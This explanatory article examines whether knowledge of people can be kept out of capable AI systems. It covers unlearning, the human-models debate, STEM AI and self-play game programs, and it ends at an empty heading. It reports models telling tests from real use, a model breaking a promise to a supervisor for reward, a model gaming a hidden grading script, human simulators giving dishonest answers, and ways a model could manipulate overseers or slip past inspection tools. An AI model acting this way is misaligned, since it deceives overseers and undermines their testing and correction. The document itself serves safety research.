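# How much knowledge of humans can be removed from a capable AI system's training

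## What a model can know about people, and where it learns it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, and much of that text is about people. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building capable systems that know much less about people, because a system that cannot predict human thought should find it harder to manipulate anyone or to fool the people who check it. A developer could try this by training only on fields such as board games or mathematical proofs, by filtering knowledge of people out of the text before training, or by removing it from a trained model. Judging these methods requires knowing what the knowledge consists of, where a model learns it, and what would count as removing it.

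### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose a city council asks an AI system to design a new bus network. Much of the job is calculation using a street map, the number of vehicles, and a table of how many trips begin and end in each district. A program could produce routes with no other information about people than that table.

Facts about people and societies would improve a model's transport plans. For example, it would help to know that hospital cleaners finish work after the last bus has gone, that schools close in August, that a weekly market blocks the main square, and that the councillor for transport lost a vote on an earlier plan.

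Psychology covers how people reason, what mistakes they make and what persuades them. It also includes theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. A bus planner needs to know that passengers tend to resent a minute waiting at the stop more than a minute on the bus, and that many would rather drive than change buses twice. The same knowledge would help a system word the public consultation so that residents overlook the routes they are about to lose. This is manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. Persuasion is the wider term and includes honest argument.

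A system can also know about its own overseers: how its developers train it, who or what grades its answers, and how a test differs from ordinary use. A system that knew the council would score plans in a simulator covering only weekdays could raise its score by cutting Sunday services. Researchers usually discuss this as part of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own nature and context. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often understood what they were for. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one of the main developments of the preceding year was that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

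A human model is the part of a system that predicts what people believe, want, approve of or do. It can draw on all kinds of knowledge about people at once, but a source of training data can contain one kind and little or none of another. For example, a census table holds facts about millions of people but almost no psychology, and the source code of a grading program reveals a good deal about a system's overseers without mentioning anyone.

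### What each stage of training adds

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the error. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run in full at the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Building the base model took over 90% of the computing power.

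At this stage, a model learns facts directly from text that states them, but it learns psychology mostly by inference. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the passage, including that person's beliefs and goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A base model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which required it to represent what David wanted and what Linda did not know. The training data need not state a rule about rivals and references for a model to do this. Similarly, a model gets better at predicting the next reply in a forum thread about late buses by learning what annoys passengers.

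The usual measure of how much psychology a model acquires this way is the false-belief task. A character puts a book in a box and leaves, somebody else moves the book to a basket, and the tester asks where the first character will look. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran 192 such passages through 41 models with downloadable weights and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places. Fourteen of the models (34%) were sensitive to what the character had seen. The best model got 74.5% right, compared with about 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

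Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested saved copies of the Olmo 2 and Pythia models from successive points in training to find when they become able to infer what a character thinks. Performance rose above chance late in pretraining, and only in models that were large enough and had seen enough text. The Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as Olmo 2, stayed at chance at every size. Later training helped most on the hardest items, where the passage does not mention what the character thinks.

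These are small models, and the task is in dispute. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched people on false-belief tasks in one comparison, but that its training data probably included the test items. Kosinski avoided that problem by using forty newly written tasks, and found GPT-4 about level with six-year-old children. Ullman gave the older GPT-3.5 stories with small changes that removed the false belief, and the model often answered as if nothing had changed. The scores are therefore a rough guide at best. Still, the ability appears late and depends on the quantity of text, which suggests that a model builds it up from very many documents, few of which are about psychology. That would make it harder to remove than a fact.

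Models also acquire some knowledge of tests during pretraining. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested it on real chat requests and questions from a published honesty test. When given one of each and read at the best layer, the probe correctly distinguished them more than 70% of the time in all six models. In Olmo 3, the distinction was already present in the base model, grew stronger in the next stage of training and then held steady. The probe may be partly detecting style, since benchmark questions do not read much like chat.

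The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, training the model by trial and error so that actions that earn reward become more likely. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the tasks have checkable answers, as in mathematics or code.

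Human feedback directly teaches a model what people approve of. If reviewers like bus plans with confident summaries, the model will learn to write confident summaries, whether or not the plans are sound. Developers often train a second model to predict the reviewers' judgments, and this second model is literally a human model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied the same technique to persuasion. They used 56,283 political conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a person's opinion would move, and had it choose among at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. With this selector, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, moved opinions by about nine percentage points, up from about six. A developer could remove this gain by detaching the selector, but could not remove psychology learned in pretraining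 that way.

Even training on verifiable rewards, which seems to be the stage with the least to teach about people, involves an overseer, namely whatever checks the answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned these on invented documents, some stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and others that it rewards honesty. They then gave the model a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents supplied the beliefs, but the influence of such beliefs on the model's conduct grew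 over the run. In a separate case that Højmark and colleagues describe, a model found a hidden grading script among its working files and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. A model can evidently learn about its overseers from a task with no people in it, although o3 had already been through ordinary pretraining.

### From human-sparse to human-rich data

A human-sparse domain is a field whose training data says little about people. The table runs from the sparsest common sources to the richest.

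| Data source | Persons and societies | Psychology | Overseers and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Nothing | Nothing | The condition for winning |
| Protein sequences | The biology of the human body, if human proteins are in the set | Nothing | Nothing |
| Formal proofs | A few names in labels and comments | Hints of what people find worth proving | The rules of the proof checker |
| Code with comments | Names, laws and customs built into programs | Comments, complaints, interface design | Test suites and grading scripts |
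| Scientific papers | Medicine, economics, history | Research on reasoning and persuasion | Papers on how developers train and test AI |
| The web | Nearly everything | Arguments, advice, gossip, fiction | News and discussion of AI tests |

General-purpose models get most of their data from the bottom of the table. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic documents 13.6% and code 6.9%. Formal proofs make up a very small share. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that in the preceding model's mix, the category for mathematical proofs and code contains 11.8 billion of about 3.9 trillion tokens, or 0.3%.

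A source in which little of the text is about people can still contain a lot about them in total. Olmo 3's training data includes 409 billion tokens of code. If 1% of those tokens were in comments or messages about people, that would be about 4 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion the model was trained on from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and, separately, by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections and forums 8.3%. Politics accounted for 7.9%, social life and religion for 4.8% each, and science and technology for only 4.1%. Transportation, which includes public transport and commuting, accounted for 2.7%. Topic and format were almost independent of each other, so a developer who kept only the transportation pages for the bus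 planner would still be keeping blogs, reviews and arguments.

Ordinary quality filters already change this mix, but they don't consistently reduce the share of text about people. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter for educational value, cuts social life to 1.3% and raises science and technology to 15.8%, but also raises religion to 8.1% and politics to 8.5%.

### What "removed" can mean

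A model may lack knowledge because it was not trained on the relevant data. Training in a human-sparse domain aims at this, as does data filtering, which removes chosen material before training. The model may also have learned from the data, with the developer disabling the result afterwards. In knowledge localisation, the developer trains the model so that chosen knowledge collects in particular parts, then disables those parts. Or the knowledge may only be suppressed, so that the weights still hold it but the usual questions no longer bring it out.

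An AI system that plans bus routes might be supposed to know nothing about what persuades residents. If it never saw such material, it can only guess from the rest of its training. If the part of the model that holds this knowledge is switched off, the system guesses just as badly until someone switches that part back on. If the knowledge is suppressed, the system may fail a question in English and answer it correctly in French. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that paraphrases and questions in other languages are often enough to recover content that a model had supposedly forgotten.

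The method most prone to this confusion is unlearning, which means changing an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for a stricter idea. Call the full training data D. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence should be removed, and the retain set R is the rest of D. Unlearning is exact if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on R alone, and approximate if the difference between the two stays within a stated tolerance. Retraining on R meets the definition trivially, but *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out that doing so for every request often takes too many resources to be practical. Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. There, the forget set is material that merely represents the unwanted subject, and the retain set is material on which the model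 should still perform well.

The looser usage is hard to avoid for knowledge of humans, because nobody can list the documents from which a model learned psychology. Even a single fact has unclear boundaries. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still mention that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The boundaries of "what persuades people" are far less clear.

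Any test of removal therefore has to measure both what the model lost on the forget set and what it kept on the retain set. A bus planner that refuses every request would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless. The loss should be judged against a model retrained without the forget set. That model would still answer some of the forget-set questions correctly by inference, so a score of zero can be a sign that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

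Output scores alone cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge, because it can fail every question on a subject while the relevant internal features remain intact. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The experiment located internal features specific to the forgotten category and amplified them while the model was running. With most of the methods, the model then recognised the category again at high rates. Language models may behave differently from image classifiers.

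A more common check is relearning, in which the tester briefly fine-tunes the altered model on a small amount of material from the forget set, or something close to it, and measures how fast the old performance returns. If the altered model recovers much faster than a model that never saw the material, most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The comparison is necessary because any model can learn a subject from scratch.

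## Arguments for and against keeping human models out of AI

Most plans for making AI safe give the system more knowledge of people. Developers who want an AI system to do what people want usually let it learn from people's choices, ratings and corrections, which gives it a human model. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the risks of this, and called for practical work on powerful systems without human models. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They did not consider their case decisive, and raised several of the main objections themselves.

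### Checking a design that looks good

Their main example resembles the council's bus planner. A developer asks a powerful AI system to design mass transit for a new city. Since nobody is sure the system is safe, the developer first runs it on data from imaginary cities, some of them outlandish. Reviewers then examine the designs and the system's supporting arguments and figures, and everything looks reasonable. The developer has to decide whether that is enough to start building.

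Kumar and Garrabrant argued that people's approval of an AI system's design is better evidence that the design is good if the system has no human model. They distinguished people's actual preferences, or what they would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether those preferences are being met, such as approving a plan after an afternoon's reading. A system with a human model can predict those judgments and search for designs that people will approve of. It can find good designs this way, but it can also find bad ones with reassuring summaries, which may be easier to produce. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone aims at it. A system that understands transport but not people cannot aim at approval when it designs a transport plan.

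An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the system produces 100 designs, of which 20 are good. The reviewers approve 90% of the good designs, which makes 18, and 10% of the 80 bad ones, which makes 8. The chance that an approved design is good is then 18/26, or 69%. Now suppose the system has learned what pleases the reviewers, so that 60% of its bad designs look good to them. They approve 48 bad designs along with the same 18 good ones, and the chance that an approved design is good falls to 18/66, or 27%.

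The reviewers are just as careful as before, but their approval is weaker evidence that a design is good. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the approval rate for good designs to the rate for bad ones. Before review, the odds that a design is good are 1 to 4. If reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, the ratio is 9, and approval raises the odds to 9 to 4. If they approve 90% of good designs and 60% of bad ones, the ratio is 1.5, and approval raises the odds only to 1.5 to 4. If they approved 90% of both, approval would not change the odds.

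This calculation keeps the share of good designs at 20%, but a system that understands passengers should design better networks. If 60% of bad designs look good, the share of good designs would have to triple, from 20% to 60%, for 69% of approved designs to be good again. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a similar objection in an online discussion in February 2021. He agreed that making audits less independent adds to the risk, but thought this mattered far less than building the system well in the first place. He added that a system whose designs suit people must already hold some information about what people want, so no audit of it is fully independent. Neither side put numbers on the two effects.

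Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that a developer can overfit to the reviewers even when the system has no human model. When the reviewers spot a flaw, the developer repairs the system and tries again, and after enough rounds the surviving version may have flaws they cannot see. But this selection happens only once per round, whereas a system with a human model can search for pleasing designs the whole time it runs. They compared this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers, where the higher the score, the less it measures the student's grasp of the subject.

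### What a faulty system could do with its knowledge

Even a developer with a correct theory of safe AI might make a mistake in building it. Kumar and Garrabrant considered the systems a team might build by mistake while aiming for a particular design. They wanted all of these systems to be harmless, and expected knowledge of people to make the worst of them worse. As a toy example, suppose a programmer types a minus sign instead of a plus. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but a system meant to satisfy people would work to make them miserable. Knowledge of people's values can also attract threats. If a system cares about what its users value, somebody else can extort it by threatening those things.

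Manipulation is the most direct danger. A system might do things its overseers would forbid, such as breaking into a secure computer, hiding what it is doing, or talking them out of an inspection. All of this is easier with a psychological model that predicts the overseers' mistakes and the loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that a system with accurate models of people is only a small change away from one that uses those models to manipulate them.

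Their last two concerns are more speculative. A system that models people in enough detail might, without anyone intending it, run computations that matter morally, for instance because they feel pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such computations "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human models made this only slightly more likely.

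In the 2021 discussion, Shah accepted the point about manipulation and little else. The sign error assumes that developers install a fixed mathematical goal that nobody can later correct, and he did not find that picture of AI compelling. Threats work only against a system that cares about people, and he would rather have a system that cares. A society that aligned its AI would presumably stop mind crime fairly soon. If he is right, the case for keeping human models out rests mostly on audits and manipulation. Both depend much more on a system's knowledge of psychology and of its overseers than on its knowledge of social facts such as market days and school holidays.

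### How much a useful system has to know

A system without a human model has no obvious use. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that even if it could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to turn that power into a better future. Developers who spell out a task usually leave out things they care about, which is one reason to let a system infer what people mean. Some tasks may also require copying aspects of human thought that contain a lot of information about people. Even a seemingly neutral task reveals a little about whoever set it.

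Shah had put the objection more strongly in a 2019 comment on the original post. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, he argued, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information can halve the possibilities. For example, a hypothetical bus network that depends on 30 yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ versions, or about a billion, so picking out the one the city wants takes 30 bits. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" supplies only a few of those bits. Shah worried that if such a rule were strict enough to prevent every catastrophe, the system would never do anything.

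Shah concluded that the most useful systems will be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Such a system understands people very well and therefore has a human model, even if nobody designed one into it. He compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which he took to run on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. Kumar and Garrabrant had listed some safety research that needs no human model, including ways to interrupt a system safely, limit its side effects or confine it. Shah thought most of this work only appears to need no human model, because it deals with safety and leaves usefulness aside.

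The same number of bits can carry different kinds of information. A table of trips gives a bus planner a lot of information about where passengers need to go, but almost none about what would persuade them to accept a worse service. People can also supply many of the bits by writing a detailed specification. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested something similar, in which people, or systems that do not model people, would turn each useful task into one that makes no reference to humans. This could work for designing a bridge or a battery, but it works badly for a personal assistant, whose users cannot write down in advance everything they will want, and Shah's objection is strongest there.

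He also doubted that developers would accept the loss, because if systems with human models are more useful, a developer who avoids them will fall behind. Shah saw two exceptions: governments and companies might coordinate worldwide to ban dangerous systems, or one developer might get so far ahead that it could use even a weaker system to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones. He thought the second case particularly unlikely. The AI would have to help change the course of the world without being able to predict how society would react, so it could only carry out plans that people had devised, perhaps with the help of some powerful new technology.

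### STEM AI

One way to avoid the objection is to give up general usefulness and choose tasks that require little information about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes such a plan, called STEM AI. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools, which inspect what happens inside the model, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else. The hope is that the model can solve very hard technical problems but is much less able to deceive anyone.

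Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, judged all eleven proposals by the same four criteria. One was outer alignment, which a proposal meets if people would like a model that did perfectly what its training rewards. STEM AI probably doesn't meet it. Hubinger thought the best possible solver of technical problems would have goals that set it against humans, since some goals, such as gaining resources, help with almost any task. A real model might stop short of that extreme, and could be easier to keep short of it without a model of humans.

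Inner alignment is the problem of getting training to produce a model that pursues the intended objective. Confining a model's reasoning to technical problems does not quite solve it, because the model could build a second model as part of a solution, and the second model might reason about the outside world. Hubinger saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from doing any optimisation of its own, meaning any search for the option that best serves some goal, or they could make that optimisation myopic, so that the model picks each output by a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences. He expected either to be easier without human models, because a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

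The other two criteria concern competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a leading team could use it without losing its lead. Hubinger thought this would depend on how well machine learning handles technical problems compared with language, and he cited existing progress in theorem proving and protein folding. A method is performance-competitive if the finished system does what people want advanced AI for. Restricting a system to technical problems rules out most possible uses, but he thought advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could still be worth more than anything other kinds of AI would bring, and might cure major diseases.

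Hubinger's most serious reservation was that, of the eleven proposals, only STEM AI would produce a system that cannot do alignment research, because aligning AI with people requires thinking about people. STEM AI could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. A developer might use it for work that helps alignment indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but Hubinger found it unclear how far that would work. The objection applies mainly if STEM AI comes first. Developers have since built general language models trained on the web, and those can at least attempt alignment research. Because these models already exist and know about people, building a STEM AI now would do nothing to reduce the risk they pose.

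### Telling physics apart from people

STEM AI relies on tools that can detect whether a system is thinking about people. By 2021 Garrabrant had come to see this as the strongest reason for avoiding human models, although the original post had not mentioned it. He explained why in a conversation with Shah on 28 February that year, and Bensinger (2021) published the edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

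Garrabrant had long said that modelling people is close to manipulating them. He believed that a system modelling people might start manipulating them, but his main worry was that an observer looking inside the system could not tell which it was doing. A system that predicts how its overseer will react to an explanation makes much the same calculation whether the explanation is clear or deceptive. He guessed that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell superhuman reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of telling an honest use of a human model from a manipulative one.

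He concluded that a safety boundary can exclude a lot of harmless behaviour, as long as it excludes all the dangerous behaviour and leaves enough inside to be useful. He thought observers might be able to enforce the boundary "Think about transistors and never about people". Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that it gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation.

Garrabrant suggested how enforcement might start. A lender that wants credit scores to be independent of race can train a second program to guess each applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring model, and penalise the scoring model whenever the guess is right. He imagined a far better version that would look for thoughts about people. One difficulty is that guessing race tests the scoring model because race varies between applicants, but there is only one human species to ask about. If the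 second program learns how people think, it can answer every question without looking inside the model. If the developer keeps the second program too weak to learn this, the model may hold the knowledge in a form the program cannot read. Garrabrant said that the right measure was a concept nobody had invented yet.

Removing knowledge of humans may also not be enough. A listener pointed out that a system could reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running it, without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant also found such reasoning worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans, and feared that a system might need it to do anything very powerful. Shah agreed that anyone following this plan should probably exclude general reasoning about agents. That would mean excluding parts of mathematics, such as decision theory, as well as psychology.

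### What the system learns from its task and from its overseers

Garrabrant observed that most safety plans of the time built human models into their methods. One such plan is iterated distillation and amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of an AI system, a new system learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. Shah did not think this conflicted much with avoiding human models. He wanted to treat a system's knowledge of people as a matter of degree, say on a scale from 0 to 10, and claimed that its place on the scale depends mainly on its task. A system for sales and marketing would be near the top and one for physics near the bottom, regardless of who provides the feedback.

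Kumar and Garrabrant had treated the choice as closer to binary, between modeling people very well and not modeling them at all. A reader of the Bensinger transcript asked about something in between, a system with the social understanding of a five-year-old and unlimited ability at physical tasks.

Garrabrant replied to Shah that feedback can teach a system about people even when the task does not. They came to agree on a distinction between feedback on results and feedback on process. If an overseer only checks whether an engine design works in a simulator, the system learns about engines. If the overseer also reads the reasoning and marks which steps are acceptable, the marks contain information about how people think, which the system will learn. Shah said he had not appreciated this beforehand and had begun with a stronger claim. He guessed, using figures he said were made up, that process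 feedback might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but a marketing system's by only 1%.

If a system has very little knowledge of humans, ten times as much may still be too little for manipulation, and neither man claimed to know whether it would be. Feedback on results can also teach a system about its overseers. Højmark and colleagues describe such a case, involving a hidden grading script, although that knowledge is about a test and involves little psychology.

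Developers could avoid process feedback altogether, but the system would then have to discover for itself how to reason, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolution. It might reason in ways that people find alien and hard to inspect. With process feedback, the reasoning is more familiar, but the system learns about its overseers and the clear boundary disappears. Garrabrant saw these as different kinds of risk and did not know which was greater. Since almost everyone was working on oversight, he wanted more people to look at the alternative.

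Shah thought overseeing an AI was worthwhile even though it reveals knowledge about humans to the AI. He rated iterated amplification as more than 100 times as likely to work as STEM AI, taking into account whether the whole plan could succeed. He expected that learning how to reason from people would nearly always be easier than rediscovering it, although he granted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had done superhuman science without a human model.

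His view of the danger depended on how capable the system is. He thought STEM AI was less risky for a system somewhat smarter than people, because a system that knows nothing about people can hardly plan a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. A vastly more capable system with goals of its own would have reason to seek resources, and so to study the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them quickly. With process feedback, developers could at least hope they had made such a system try to do what they want.

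Garrabrant agreed that keeping a system ignorant of people could only be a temporary safeguard. To show how it might be used, he described a plan he called silly, in which the system would turn Jupiter into a computer and invent a way to scan brains, and simulated people would then work out what to do next. He saw a small but non-negligible chance of saving the world with systems that do not model people. Shah would have bet against it, though perhaps not with 99% confidence.

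They did agree that society should steer AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Another reader asked why companies would give up whatever gets the best results most cheaply. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably judged them about equally strong. He supposed Garrabrant would say that any plan would include some hard step.

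### Hiding people from a system that answers questions

Even if oversight teaches a system about its overseers, a developer might still oversee it while hiding as much about them as possible. In June 2021 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, considered whether this would make a model more honest. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions that people can answer with confidence. The model might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person would answer. The two policies give identical answers on the training questions but different ones on questions that people would get wrong.

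The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two cases in which the observations look the same. In the first, a diamond is on a pedestal, and in the second, it is gone. When asked whether the diamond is still there, a model that reports its own information about the diamond answers yes in the first case and no in the second. A "human simulator", which predicts what a person would say, answers yes in both.

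An AI that has never learned anything about people has no ready-made model of them to answer with. Christiano accepted that complete ignorance would remove this route to dishonesty, but he doubted that it was possible. Every object people have made contains hints about how they think, and the AI could use these hints to predict their answers. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

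A model can also fail in the same way without prior knowledge of people. It can use its understanding of the world to generate an observation, such as a video of the pedestal, and then work out what a person watching the video would believe. This goes wrong whenever the video is misleading. Christiano argued that hiding information about people from the model does not prevent this, because the training answers show how people interpret what they see.

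His broader complaint was that the method amounts to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by keeping its design secret. The hidden facts stay the same while the model gets better at working things out, so the protection weakens as the danger grows. Cryptographers prefer to assume that an attacker knows the whole design and lacks only a secret key. Christiano hoped for something similar, in which other AI systems take part in the training and make it too complex for the model to predict. That complexity would grow as the AI systems improve.

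The objection that a model could reconstruct the removed knowledge seems strongest for knowledge of overseers and tests. A grading script has few rules, and a capable model might infer them from a handful of rewards. Psychology is probably harder to reconstruct from limited evidence, since models seem to learn it from very many documents.

Christiano did concede that hiding information about people breaks the two specific arguments he had given in earlier posts for why training a model to answer honestly is hard. If everything else failed, he could imagine going back to those arguments to look for further loopholes. But he was "not nearly that desperate yet", and he strongly preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training.

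## Games learned through self-play

Board games provide the clearest cases of superhuman ability without knowledge of people. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can practise without human examples. In self-play, which is reinforcement learning against copies of itself, the program produces its own training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, starts from random moves and learns only by playing itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

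### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes the position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1. The value estimates the chance that the player whose turn it is will win. The network begins with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

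The program improves on the network's guess by looking ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had it run 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from the same position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

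Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network gave move A a probability of 60%, and the 80 simulations of A had a slightly favourable average value of 0.1. It gave move B only 10%, but the four simulations of B averaged 0.4. Move A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and move B scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.6. The next simulation therefore follows B. If its average stays high, most of the remaining simulations will follow B too.

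The program chooses its move according to how many simulations each one received. After the game, it adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following error, plus a small penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term compares the network's value v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's probabilities π, summed over all moves. If the search gave B 75%, the network learns to give B close to 75% before any search. The next search starts from a better guess and finds still better moves. The results correct the values, since the network will tend to lose from positions it overrates.

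A new version of the network starts generating the training games only if it beats the current best in more than 55% of 400 test games. The first full run took three days and 4.9 million games. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go they built in, none of which describes people: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and that rotating or reflecting a position does not change it.

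### What the human games were worth

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

Much of this 1,446-point gap comes from differences between the two programs' networks, not from the use of human games. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. It reached a rating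 of 4,858 and lost a match to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11.

The most direct test compared the self-play network with one of the same design that learned only to imitate moves from amateur games. The imitation network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training and 51.3% for the larger self-play network after 40 days. The imitation network played better at the start, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours.

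DeepMind's AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018) reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6, and drawing the rest.

The prediction scores are also evidence of how much a system can work out about people without data from them. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, yet it picked the professional's move about half the time, out of what are often hundreds of legal moves. Strong players tend to find the same good moves. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred previously unknown variations.

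That makes it a fair model of expert play but a poor one of human error. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared chess programs on how well they predict ordinary players' moves. Networks trained on human games at a particular skill level predicted those players' moves better than Stockfish or Leela, an open program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. A network trained on human games could also predict when a player was about to blunder, and a manipulator needs knowledge of human error more than knowledge of expert play.

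### StarCraft without human games

In the video game StarCraft II, players build economies and armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. At any moment a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions. Random play almost never produces a working strategy, because a strategy takes thousands of steps and the reward comes only at the end of the game.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). Reinforcement learning against a league of its own past versions and specialised rivals then took it above 99.8%. Human games still shaped this later stage, because the training penalised AlphaStar for straying far from the imitated play and rewarded it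 for following the order in which human players had constructed their buildings and units. In a smaller comparison, an agent trained with no human data was far weaker than one that only imitated people.

That agent lacked knowledge of StarCraft, which the developers happened to get from people. Human games served as a list of strategies worth trying. Developers can sometimes supply such guidance in another way. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, used no human games and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It trained for ten months, and its developers wrote a detailed reward for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold and destroying towers. Someone who understands the game has to write such a reward, but the system learns almost nothing about people from it.

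Self-play can also work in games with hidden information. In the board game Stratego, players cannot see the rank of enemy pieces. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game, including how to bluff, entirely by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, a site where people play Stratego online.

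### Why two-player contests are different

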